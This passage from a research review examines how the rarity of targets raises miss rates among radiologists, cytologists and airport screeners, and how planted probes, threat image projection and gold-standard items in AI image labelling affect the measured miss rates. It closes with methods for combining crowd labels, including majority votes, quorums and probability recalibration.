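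But this second argument is weak, because a difference in the consequences of false alarms would produce the same pattern. A false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, but one in the laboratory has no consequences, so a radiologist there can flag anything doubtful. This lower criterion would lead to fewer misses and more false alarms even if prevalence had no effect.

Knowing that someone will check the answers could also make people more careful. In Miyazaki's tool search, filming participants lowered the miss rate at 2% prevalence by about 3 percentage points, far less than the 18-point gap between clinic and laboratory. But the participants were students looking for hammers and saws, and professionals may care more about a test of their own skill.

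Time pressure is harder to assess because the paper gives no reading times for the clinic, where radiologists read screening mammograms in batches, hours or days after the scan. The laboratory session allowed about 1.8 minutes per case. If radiologists had less time or more interruptions in the clinic, this could account for some of the extra misses.

Two other explanations are less likely: that the six radiologists in the laboratory were better than the other eight, and that they remembered the cases. Those six had made 41% of the readings in the clinic, and the pattern was the same when the researchers used only these readings, although with less statistical power. Removing every case that a radiologist had already seen in the clinic didn't change the pattern either.

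A future study could avoid some of these problems by taking place entirely in the hospital. Evans and colleagues suggest planting cases both in ordinary screening and among women already called back for further tests, where cancer is much more common. Radiologists would then believe the patients were real in both settings, though the two jobs would still differ in other ways.

### Cytologists, baggage screeners and ID checkers

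Cytologists examine cells for signs of diseases such as cervical cancer. In 2011, Evans and another group of colleagues showed photographs of cells to cytologists in Boston and South Wales. Everyone knew it was a test at both prevalences, so the study avoids the problem of comparing a clinic with a laboratory. When 50% of the photographs showed abnormal cells, the Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal ones. When only 2% or 5% did, the group missed 30%. In South Wales, the miss rate rose from 27% to 42%. The two groups saw different photographs, so these figures can't be used to tell which group was better.

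The increases of 13 and 15 percentage points are only slightly smaller than the 18 points in the mammogram study. This makes it more plausible that rarity caused much of the gap in that study, although the effect could differ in size between cells and mammograms. The cytologists' test was also less realistic than their clinical work, because they judged photographs instead of their patients' slides.

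Newly trained airport screeners also showed the effect when Wolfe and other colleagues tested them in 2013. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite that experiment as evidence that trained security officers aren't immune to the effect. The experiment didn't test whether years at a checkpoint would help. But long experience didn't protect the radiologists in the mammogram study, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices when they pooled experiments.

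Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson found a similar result in identity checks. Professional screeners, like novices, had trouble detecting fake IDs when these were rare, and experience and training didn't make them more accurate.

Professional skill and a low-prevalence effect can easily coexist, because training may raise a radiologist's d' but doesn't make tumours more common.

### More than a stricter criterion

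Chen and Howe, who also tested adding known targets to a breast screening task, concluded from the mammogram data that low prevalence lowers d' as well. The average rates in the table above give the following values:

| | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 1.79 | −0.28 |

If d' had stayed at 1.79, a criterion strict enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%. Misses actually rose to 30%, so a criterion shift alone doesn't fit these numbers well. But the clinic figures come from only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, and chance could produce a drop in d' of this size.

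Chen and Howe write that prevalence also changed d' for the cytologists and the newly trained airport screeners, but not in an earlier laboratory search of X-rayed luggage. The summary of a research grant to Wolfe's laboratory, listed on Grantome, likewise states that a stricter criterion can't explain the whole effect. It gives early quitting, which can lower the measured d', as a second cause.

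The average d' didn't change reliably in the pooled experiments, but early quitting may matter more in some professional searches than in the typical experiment. A mammogram case has at least four large images, often with older ones for comparison, so a radiologist who quits early can leave many places unsearched. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody tracked the radiologists' eyes in the clinic.

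The radiologists' criterion also moved much less than an ideal observer's would have. At a d' of about 1.6, the best criterion under Maniscalco and colleagues' formula moves by 2.9 when prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, as long as a miss stays equally bad relative to a false alarm. The radiologists' moved by 0.44. Although they missed 30% of the cancers, they were much more willing to flag a mammogram in the clinic than someone who wanted the fewest wrong calls would have been, presumably because missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

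### Planted cancers as a routine check

Hospitals can also estimate miss rates without planting anything, by reviewing a woman's earlier mammograms after a cancer appears. Evans and colleagues cite rates from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows about the later cancer. A reviewer who knows where the tumour is can easily see signs of it that the first reader could reasonably have dismissed.

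Planted cases reduce this problem because the answer is known before anyone reads them. Evans and colleagues propose planting them routinely to assess individual radiologists or whole departments. In their study, planting the cases was laborious because each needed a false identity and a matching medical history, and someone had to keep the results out of official records.

The study was also far too small to assess individual radiologists. Each saw about eight planted cases, roughly four of them cancers. A radiologist who missed one cancer would have a miss rate of 25%, and one who missed two would have a rate of 50%, but that difference could easily be luck.

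A test with many targets gives more information about each person in less time, and it may still help identify the better searchers. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 students looked for a T among Ls at both 50% and 10% prevalence. Their scores (hits minus false alarms) at the two prevalences correlated at 0.67. People who did well when targets were common tended to do well when they were rare, but with many exceptions. If this also holds for radiologists, a laboratory session like the one in the mammogram study could roughly indicate who needs more training, even though its 12% miss rate greatly understates the miss rate in the clinic.

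### Why covert airport tests are weak evidence

Airport security also uses planted cases. In covert tests, people pose as passengers and try to take forbidden items through a checkpoint. GAO, the US government's audit office, lists these tests among the ways to assess screeners, along with annual skills reviews and fictional weapons projected into X-ray images of real bags.

In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, the Transportation Security Administration failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this figure alongside the radiologists' 30% as an example of how often professionals miss rare targets.

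The two figures aren't comparable, because the radiologists' 30% is the miss rate of people reading images, while the 95% is the failure rate of a whole checkpoint. An item can get through because someone overlooks it on an X-ray, but also because a passenger hides it well, a machine doesn't detect it, or staff don't follow up an alarm. Live Science mentions that people often overlook a second or third item after finding the first, which may be another cause. The surroundings may matter too. In a pilot programme in Brussels, screeners' success rate rose by 16% when they worked in a separate area away from the noise of the checkpoint.

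A covert test also measures misses at only one prevalence. It resembles the clinic half of the mammogram study, with a few targets planted in ordinary work, but it has no second half in which the same screeners search for the same items when they are common. The 95% failure rate may be a reason to worry about the checkpoints, but it can't show how much of the failure comes from rarity.

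## Experiments that insert extra known targets

Adding known targets to a search usually helps people find more of the real targets, mainly those that resemble the added ones. In the laboratory, researchers can add far more targets than a hospital could add to its daily work, and they can compare the same people's results with and without them. The improvement may be useful for training, but it complicates measuring miss rates because the added targets can lower the rate being measured.

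### Rare targets among common ones

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, who ran the 2005 tool search, also tested what happens when targets as a whole are common but some kinds are rare. Half of the displays had a target of some kind. People missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones.

People missed more than half of the very rare targets, even though 50% of displays contained a target. If only overall prevalence mattered, they should have missed all three kinds of target about equally often. In the main experiment, where only 1% of displays contained a target, they missed 30% of them. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that common targets make rare ones harder to find, but the common targets clearly didn't keep people from missing many of the rare ones.

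*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* extends the finding to searches for more than two kinds of target. People found more common targets more often and faster, with gradual improvement across the prevalences.

Wolfe and other colleagues then added common targets as decoys in 2007. According to Chen and Howe, a decoy helped only if it belonged to the same category as the rare target. People looking for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials didn't help them find a gun that appeared on 1%.

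### Bursts of frequent targets

The same research group had more success with short bursts of high prevalence. *Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract, describes two attempts, both using simulated X-rays of bags that might hold a gun or a knife. In the first, the researchers added bursts of frequent targets to long periods with rare ones. People became more willing to report a weapon during each burst, but returned to their strict criterion as soon as it ended.

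The second attempt changed the feedback. People got no feedback while weapons were rare, but full feedback during bursts of 40 trials in which half of the bags had a weapon. With the bursts, they missed 21% of the rare weapons, compared with 45% without the bursts and 18% when weapons were common throughout.

Chen and Howe describe the design of the published version, the seventh experiment in the 2007 paper. After 300 training trials, people searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence, with ten bursts spread among them. That makes 20 weapons in the ordinary trials and 200 added in the bursts, which raised the overall prevalence to about 16%.

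Caruso and colleagues think the bursts worked because people estimated how common targets were from the bursts, the only trials with feedback, and kept that estimate afterward. Some of the improvement could also come from the lack of feedback on the other trials, since the low-prevalence effect is often weaker without feedback. Separating the two explanations would require a group with neither bursts nor feedback.

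*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the bursts were the only one of the seven remedies in the 2007 paper that raised detection of rare targets. They also raised false alarms, and sensitivity (d') stayed about the same, so people had mostly become more willing to report a weapon. When later studies used bursts with cytologists and newly trained airport screeners, d' rose too. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve d' only in tasks where low prevalence had reduced it.

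It isn't clear how long the effect of a burst lasts. Chen and Howe cite studies in which the influence of high prevalence faded over a few dozen trials, but Wolfe's skin lesion data showed no measurable fading within 80 images. In the 2007 experiment, people did only about 100 ordinary trials between bursts.

### Probes spread through the work

A team that audits its reviewers would probably scatter planted errors through their normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, January 2026) reports four experiments that tested this arrangement. A probe trial is an extra item with a known target, mixed in with the real items. The researchers calculated hit rates from the real trials only, so the results show how adding probes affects the detection of real targets.

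In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Everyone did one block of 250 trials at 10% prevalence without feedback, and another with the same kind of trials plus 50 extra ones. For half of the students, the extra trials were probes scattered at random, and all of them contained a T. For the others, the extra trials came in a single burst halfway through, and half of them contained a T. After each extra trial, the screen showed for three seconds whether there had been a T and, if so, circled it in red.

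People found more of the real Ts in the block with extra trials, and they improved about as much with scattered probes as with a burst. They also took longer to decide that a display had no T, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

The second experiment tested whether probes help people find a different kind of target. 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Each display had six T-like and six O-like shapes, mostly Ls and Qs, so a person looking for a T could ignore half of the display. Among the 150 real trials, 15 had a T and 15 had an O. The proportion of Ts and Os among the 50 probes varied by group.

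The table gives the average gain in hit rate on real trials, divided by the standard deviation of people's gains. The prevalences are calculated from the number of trials with each letter.

| Share of probes with this letter | Prevalence of this letter, probes included | Gain in hit rate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
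| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Without probes, each letter had a prevalence of 10%. The gain was largest for a letter that appeared in every probe, and there was no gain for a letter that appeared in none. The standardised gain was smaller at 80% than at 50%, but this probably means little. The 50% group's scores average over both letters and so vary less between people, which makes that group's standardised gain look bigger.

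The first row is the most important for an audit. The probes doubled the share of displays with any target, from 20% to 40%, and people spent longer on displays without a target, 2.82 seconds instead of 2.67. Yet they were no better at finding the letter that never appeared in a probe, which had become slightly rarer as a share of all trials.

This result is hard to explain if the low-prevalence effect is mainly due to mind wandering, as Dewis and colleagues propose. On that account, frequent targets should have kept people's minds on the task and so helped them find both letters.

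### Where people looked

The third experiment repeated the version with an 80/20 split of probes, using an eye tracker, 32 new students and displays of 24 shapes. The hit rate rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them, and the eye tracker showed which kind of miss had become less common:

| | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed without looking at the target | 17.8% | 12.5% |
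| Missed after looking at the target | 14.2% | 11.9% |
| All misses | 32.0% | 24.4% |

The second row shows all misses minus search errors. The drop in search errors accounts for about 5 of the 8 percentage points of improvement, and only that drop was statistically significant.

People found more targets without looking at more shapes. On displays with no target, they looked at an average of 16.5 of the 24 shapes without probes and 16.8 with them, and took about seven seconds either way. But with probes, for roughly the first 12 places where their eyes stopped, they favoured shapes that resembled the frequently probed letter, such as Qs if most probes had an O. Someone who looks at only 17 of 24 shapes before giving up is more likely to look at the target if they start with shapes like it.

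Becker and colleagues call this guidance and consider it the main reason probes help. It would also explain why people in the second experiment searched for longer but were no better at finding the unprobed letter. They may have spent the extra time checking more shapes that resembled the probed letter.

This experiment is weaker evidence that the benefit is selective. Hit rates rose reliably for both letters, including the one that appeared in only 20% of the probes, and the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Only the second experiment provides a comparison with a letter that never appeared in a probe.

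The results also conflict on whether probes delay quitting. Probes made people take longer to declare a display clear in the other three experiments but not in this one. Becker and colleagues suggest that having their eyes tracked may have made people careful in both blocks, or that the larger displays may have made search times too variable for a small change to show. The second explanation doesn't fit well with their statistical analysis, in which the data were between six and seven times as likely if probes had no effect on search time as if they had one.

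### Probes without feedback

People in the first three experiments learned the answer to every probe, so feedback might have caused the improvement. In the fourth experiment, 43 people got feedback on the probes and 38 didn't. The second group had no way to tell a probe from a real trial, much as in a silent audit. Four fifths of the probes had one letter and the rest had the other.

Averaged over the two groups, the hit rates on real trials were:

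| | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently probed letter | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Rarely probed letter | 66.9% | 69.9% (not a reliable change) |

The overall gain from probes didn't differ reliably between people with and without feedback. People without feedback still found more of the frequently probed letter, by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for people with feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making people think the probed kind of target is more common.

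An audit that gives no feedback can therefore still change the miss rate it measures. The novices in the blood cell study didn't adjust to a higher prevalence without feedback, but unlike people searching for a T, they were often unsure what they had found.

Silent probes have less influence when people miss them, because a target that someone never notices can't change how common they think such targets are. Participants missed about 30% of the probes. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend feedback when the aim is to improve detection.

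Feedback may also help with rarely probed targets, but the evidence is thin. The gain for the rarely probed letter was 0.27 standard deviations with feedback and 0.02 without. The reported p value of 0.042 for the larger gain matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The feedback group was also more accurate overall, at 75.1% compared with 68.0%, but this average includes the block without probes, in which neither group got feedback. Some of the difference may therefore come from who was in each group rather than from the feedback.

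### Is it only a change of criterion?

False alarms didn't rise measurably in any of the four experiments. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that probes improve sensitivity, because false alarms should rise together with hits if probes only made people more willing to report a target.

But the expected rise was too small for this to be a strong test. In the fourth experiment, the overall hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If people started with a false alarm rate of 1%, a pure criterion shift of that size would raise it only to about 1.6%. Each block had 120 real displays without a target, so the average person would make less than one extra false alarm per block. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d' or c.

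The selective benefit is better evidence. If people had relaxed a single criterion for the whole display, they should have become more willing to report either letter, but they didn't find more of the unprobed one. They could still have had a separate criterion for each letter and relaxed only one. The eye movements count against this, because a more lenient standard for recognising an O can't explain why people looked at Qs first in displays that had no O. People also didn't reliably miss fewer of the targets they had looked at, although a modest drop could have gone undetected with 32 participants.

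The probes seem to have changed where people searched, and the bursts in the X-ray experiment seem to have changed how much evidence people required before reporting a target. Both may happen in the same job. The letters were easy to recognise once someone looked at them, so the amount of evidence people required could make little difference. A gun under other objects in an X-ray can remain doubtful even to someone looking straight at it.

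### Catch trials compared with a second reader

In breast screening, a common alternative to planting targets is to have two people read each mammogram. At Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, two radiologists read each one independently, and if they disagree, a third decides. Chen and Howe asked whether a hospital could use the second reader's time better. In their catch trial protocol, one person reads each image, and the time saved goes to reading extra images that always have a target.

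The first experiment used a faint T on a noisy background to represent a tumour and a similar L to represent a harmless growth. Seven pairs of students searched under double reading, at 4% prevalence. Thirteen of these 14 students also searched alone with catch trials, which raised the prevalence to 44%. The researchers told them in advance that the extra targets were added to raise prevalence, since a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists about this. The searchers got feedback only on the catch trials. In both protocols, other students reviewed what the searchers had flagged.

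Chen and Howe found that people probably detected more of the real targets with catch trials (odds of about 9 to 1), but probably also raised more false alarms (about 6 to 1). The odds that d' was higher were only about 3 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for a more lenient criterion. In a second experiment, fuzzy discs represented malignant tumours and sharp-edged discs represented benign ones. Hits and false alarms both rose again, and d' was about the same under the two protocols. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

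The study had no condition in which one person searched at 4% prevalence without catch trials, so it can't show how much catch trials helped a single reader. But one reader with catch trials did at least as well as two readers without them, which suggests that they may have helped a good deal. The protocols also had different rules for reviewing flagged images. With catch trials, a flagged target counted if either of two reviewers agreed, which could have raised both hits and false alarms.

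The catch trials also slowed people down, even though everyone knew that most of the targets were artificial. In the first experiment, they took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe matched the workload of the two protocols by number of images, but if everyone had answered correctly, the average image would have taken about 16 seconds with catch trials and 13 under double reading.

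An organisation that announces its planted errors can therefore expect reviewers to behave differently during the audit, at least if planted and real errors look alike. Reviewers who can't tell them apart have to search for both in the same way.

### Threat image projection

Airports have planted targets in real work for decades. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) lists three purposes: showing screeners threats more often, giving them feedback they would otherwise seldom get, and measuring how many threats each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

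*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how the threat image projection (TIP) system records responses. The system logs a hit if a screener responds to a projected threat in time, and a miss otherwise. In cabin baggage screening, it logs a "non-TIP alarm" if a screener reports a threat when it hasn't projected one. The screener sees a message in all three cases, so the feedback covers unnecessary alarms as well as misses.

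A non-TIP alarm isn't always a mistake, because the screener may have found a real weapon, and the log doesn't show which alarms were correct. The cabin system also keeps no record of bags that screeners correctly pass, so it gives a hit rate but no proper false alarm rate. A team that plants flaws without checking the other flags has the same gap. Among 333 cabin screeners, non-TIP alarm rates ranged from 0% to 19%, so some high hit rates may reflect a readiness to stop bags more than skill. Screeners of hold baggage don't see the passengers, so the system can project images of whole bags, including harmless ones, which gives a proper false alarm rate.

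Hofer and Schwaninger also checked whether the hit rate measures individual screeners consistently, by correlating each person's results on odd and even days:

| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Ratio of projected images to bags | 1:50 | 1:30 |
| Correlation after one month | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation over the whole study | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

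In cabin baggage, the scores barely distinguished better screeners from worse ones. Most screeners caught nearly all of the projected threats, so their scores differed little, and the system inserted each threat at random into the next bag, so some screeners got harder images than others. The hold system used a more difficult set of images and always showed a given bomb in the same position in the same bag. A company that scores paid labellers by planting items with known answers in their work has the same problem if those items are too easy.

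Another weakness is that some projected images look unrealistic. Screeners at one European airport rated 600 of them, and after correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that 34% of projected images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or lie at an impossible angle, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. If such flaws give projected threats away, the hit rate for them, which averaged 88% at this airport, will overstate how often screeners find real ones, and screeners may learn to look for projection errors instead of weapons.

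The public evidence on whether TIP helps screeners find real threats is thin. Becker and colleagues cite research that found threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that didn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may also have changed their training or equipment. The United States classifies performance data from the system, so outside researchers can't easily check.

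In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Gelernter argues that simulated threats would make rare events seem less rare, so screeners would be more likely to notice real ones. The letter experiments support the first claim, but the second may hold only for threats that resemble the simulated ones. Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could project every kind of threat often enough. The simulated threats may not need to match real ones exactly, because the guns and knives in the 2007 bursts weren't the same ones that people had to find in the ordinary trials. People can also search by category, so projecting a variety of weapons might help them find weapons in general, though nobody has yet tested this with probes.

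### Real flaws unlike the planted ones

Searching for letters on a screen is very different from reviewing documents, and a reviewer can't recognise an invented quotation by its shape. But reviewers with limited time still choose what to check first. If they keep finding wrong figures, they have a reason to check figures before quotations, and they may stop before reaching the quotations.

This can bias the seeding formula, N = n / (1 − m), even within the seeded batch, because reviewers may then catch planted flaws at a higher rate than real flaws of other kinds. Suppose a batch has 100 wrong figures and 100 invented quotations, and reviewers normally miss 30% of each. The team plants only wrong figures, which lowers the miss rate on figures to 21%, about the size of the change for the frequently probed letter in the fourth experiment. The miss rate on quotations stays at 30%. Reviewers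 then find 79 real wrong figures and 70 invented quotations:

| | Estimate from planted figures | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors in the batch | 189 | 200 |
| Real errors missed in the batch | 40 | 51 |
| Errors missed in a similar batch without planting | 42 | 60 |

The formula is correct for figures alone, since 79 / 0.79 is 100. Nearly all of the error in the first two rows comes from applying the miss rate for figures to quotations. A team could avoid this error by planting errors of both kinds and calculating a separate miss rate for each. The estimate in the third row would still be too low, because planting had made wrong figures unusually easy to catch.

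Repeating the audit could make the problem harder to notice. If the team plants wrong figures every month, reviewers may learn to check figures first. The measured miss rate would then keep falling even though reviewers still missed 30% of the invented quotations.

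## A field experiment on people who label images for AI

Companies that train AI systems pay people to label images. They often mix in gold-standard items, whose answers they already know, to score the labellers and give them feedback. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of gold-standard items affects how people label the other images. Blast cells appeared in either 20% or 50% of the gold-standard images, while their prevalence in the other images stayed the same. In the 50% condition, labellers missed fewer blasts among the other images but raised more false alarms.

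### Contests with hidden gold-standard images

The experiment ran on DiagnosUs, the phone app Wolfe used for the skin lesion study. Its users choose which labelling contests to enter, and in this experiment the best twelve in each contest won between $1 and $30. The analysis covers 290 people who each judged at least 200 images.

A third of the images were gold-standard items. People learned the right answer after each one, and only these items counted toward the prizes. The other two thirds stood in for unlabelled images, so people got no feedback on them, but the researchers knew the answers and could measure misses and false alarms. The app shuffled the two kinds together, so people couldn't easily tell them apart before answering.

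The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Two groups answered yes or no to whether each image showed a blast, and two used a slider to give the probability that it did. For each type of answer, blasts made up 20% of one group's gold-standard images and 50% of the other's. In all four groups, 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts.

When 20% of the gold-standard images showed blasts, the average person missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the normal cells. The figures were similar for both types of answer when a probability above 50% was counted as a yes. When 50% of the gold-standard images showed blasts, people missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more normal cells with both types of answer, and the two error rates were much closer together.

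Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Normal cells outnumbered blasts four to one among the unlabelled images, so raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds four times as many mistakes as lowering the miss rate by one point removes.

An older study of shopping searches also found a benefit from balanced training questions. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, had online workers label search results as matching, not matching, off topic or spam. Five groups of workers got different mixes of training questions, then labeled test results of which 82.7% were "not matching". Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when about half of the training answers were "not matching". They were 85.0% accurate when 84% of the training answers were "not matching", which is close to the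 share in the test. Individual workers, however, were most accurate with the 84% mix. Only 17 to 37 workers per group passed the training, so luck may explain some of these differences.

### What else the balanced images changed

The DiagnosUs experiment can't show why people flagged more cells, because the 50% condition changed several things at once. Gold-standard items were a third of all images, so total prevalence rose too:

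20% condition: 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 20% = 20%

50% condition: 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 50% = 30%

People might have flagged more cells for this reason alone, just as silent probe trials helped people find more letters in the laboratory.

The best strategy for winning a prize also differed between the conditions. Only gold-standard items counted, so it was best to treat every image as if it came from that set. Someone who answered "no" to every image would have scored 80% in the 20% condition but only 50% in the 50% condition. The error rates in the 20% condition correspond to a d' of about 1.5. At that d', Maniscalco and colleagues' formula gives a best criterion of 0.92 for 20% prevalence and 0 for 50%, so the contest itself rewarded people in the 50% condition for flagging images more readily.

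People in the 50% condition also got more practice with blasts. Over 200 images, they got feedback on about 33 blasts, compared with 13 in the 20% condition. This could have made blasts easier to recognise, although Lyu and colleagues found no reliable improvement in d' from feedback on similar images.

Feedback probably mattered more than total prevalence, since the novices Lyu and colleagues tested didn't adjust to a higher prevalence without feedback. Wolfe found that people on DiagnosUs were more lenient at 50% prevalence with feedback than without it. But neither study tested the effect of prizes separately.

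For a clearer experiment, researchers could show everyone the same balanced gold-standard images but give only half of the people feedback on them. To keep total prevalence at 20% while testing feedback and prizes, they could reduce blasts to 5% of the unlabelled images.

Epping and colleagues recommend using two sets of known items, one at natural prevalence to measure performance and another with more targets to give feedback. But if both sets go into the same stream of work, the feedback will probably lower the measured miss rate too.

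### When more votes cause more misses

Labelling companies often collect several answers for each image and use the majority answer. This reduces random errors but can make a shared bias worse. Epping and colleagues showed this by reanalysing data that Trueblood and colleagues published in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021). In one experiment, 57 students judged two blocks of 80 blood cells at 50% prevalence, then twelve blocks at either 10% or 90%. They knew the prevalence but got no feedback after the practice blocks.

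At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. Suppose three such students vote on a blast, and each has an independent chance p of 0.489 of recognising it. The majority is right if all three recognise it or exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484

A majority vote of three students therefore misses 51.6% of blasts, slightly more than one student does. A majority vote of seven would miss 52.4%. If each student instead recognised 60% of blasts, a majority vote of three would recognise 65% and a majority vote of seven would recognise 71%.

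The real votes followed this pattern. At 10% prevalence, misses increased as the number of voters rose from one to seven. At 90%, where people wrongly flagged more than half of the normal cells, false alarms increased instead. In a second experiment, 39 students judged cells at 25%, 50% and 75% prevalence, and larger groups made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Majority voting can fail even if people make their mistakes independently, as in the three-student example. But *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) derives conditions under which a large crowd's majority vote recovers every class, however rare. For each class, there must be enough labellers who recognise it better than chance to outweigh those who do worse than chance.

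Voting can also raise the miss rate for some kinds of target even when the average miss rate is below 50%. For example, 20% of people might miss each obvious blast and 60% might miss each subtle one. If half of the blasts are subtle, the average person misses 40%. A vote among three people would lower this to 38% but raise the miss rate on subtle blasts from 60% to 65%.

One solution is to require fewer votes. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that majority voting is often not the best rule when people can make both misses and false alarms, and that a quorum (a set number of votes) can replace it. Suppose seven people each miss 51.1% of blasts and wrongly flag 10% of normal cells, all independently:

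| Votes needed to flag a cell | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 (a majority) | 52% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 7 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 2 of 7 | 7% | 15% |

Real votes would improve less than this, because people tend to struggle with the same images.

Trueblood and colleagues also used a diffusion model, like the one Peltier and Becker used for visual search, to study what kind of bias people share. They analysed the answers of 96 students and 19 medical laboratory professionals. The students mostly had a response bias, meaning they leaned toward one answer before considering the image. The professionals' bias was more in how they evaluated the image. However, Trueblood and colleagues tested the professionals only at 50% and 90% prevalence (*Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making*, 2019), so the results don't show how professionals respond when blasts are rare.

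### Probabilities instead of votes

A yes/no vote also leaves out how sure each person is. *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments*, a talk by Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2023), gives the example of three people who put the probability that a mole is harmless at 55%, 60% and 5%. Two of the three would vote "harmless", but the average probability is 40%, so averaging would label the mole a melanoma.

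The talk also reports a test in which 200 people gave yes/no answers about blood cells and another 200 gave probabilities. Individuals were right 66.3% of the time in both groups, but the combined labels were right 82.9% of the time with yes/no answers and 88.2% with probabilities.

Probabilities also helped on DiagnosUs, where averaging nine people's probabilities in the 20% condition led to far fewer misses than taking a majority vote of nine yes/no answers. The app scored each probability with a quadratic rule, which makes the penalty the square of the distance from the truth. An answer of 90% is penalized 0.01 if the cell is a blast and 0.81 if it isn't. Under this rule, people do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

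### Recalibrating people and crowds

People's probabilities can be consistently too high or too low. If some answers are known, a team can estimate this bias and correct it. Epping and colleagues used a method called linear-in-log-odds recalibration:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. If b is 0, a value of a above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%, and a value between 0 and 1 moves them toward 50%. A positive b raises the corrected probability of "blast" for every image.

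The researchers found the a and b that best fitted each person's answers on the gold-standard images, and used them to correct that person's other answers. They then averaged nine people's corrected probabilities for each image and fitted the formula again, this time to the averages. In the 20% condition, the miss rates on unlabelled images were:

| Type of answer | One person | Nine people combined |
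|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | About 35–40% | 28% |
| Probabilities | About 35–40% | Much lower than for yes/no |
| Probabilities, each person recalibrated | 58% | About 55% |
| Probabilities, each person and then the crowd recalibrated | – | About 9% |

Recalibrating individuals raised the miss rate because a well-calibrated person should say "no" to many blasts when they are uncommon and hard to recognise. At 20% prevalence and a d' of 1.5, an ideal observer who minimises total errors misses 57% of blasts and wrongly flags 5% of normal cells. The recalibrated answers came close to this, with 58% misses and about 3% false alarms. In 1,000 unlabelled images, recalibration would cut total errors from about 175 to 140, while adding about 40 misses.

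Another explanation, from Epping and colleagues, is that recalibration can be unstable and overcorrect when each person judges few gold-standard items. This may have contributed, since people in the 20% condition judged as few as 13 known blasts each.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the combined probability too close to the prevalence. Suppose 20% of cells are blasts and two people with independent evidence each give a probability of 40%. The odds of a blast are 0.25 before anyone looks and 0.67 according to each person, so each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.67. Combining both gives odds of 0.25 × 2.67 × 2.67, or 1.78, which is a probability of 64%. The average is still 40%, which counts as a "no".

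In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues explain that each person's probability already accounts for the base rate, so averaging two people's probabilities counts it twice. Recalibrating the crowd's probability can correct for this. In the two-person example, recalibrating with a = 2 and b = 1.39 turns 40% into 64%.

About 75% of the images that the crowd gave an average probability of being a blast between 29% and 43% were blasts. Recalibrating the crowd moved many of these above 50%, which reduced misses to about 9% while keeping false alarms at about 3%. Larger crowds also missed fewer blasts after recalibration. Without it, the miss rate stayed around 55% however many people's answers the researchers averaged.

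Some methods leave out the constant b and only push averages away from 50%. With a at 2 and b at 0, the 40% in the example would become 31%, further from the correct 64%. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that this can happen whenever the average is on the wrong side of 50%.

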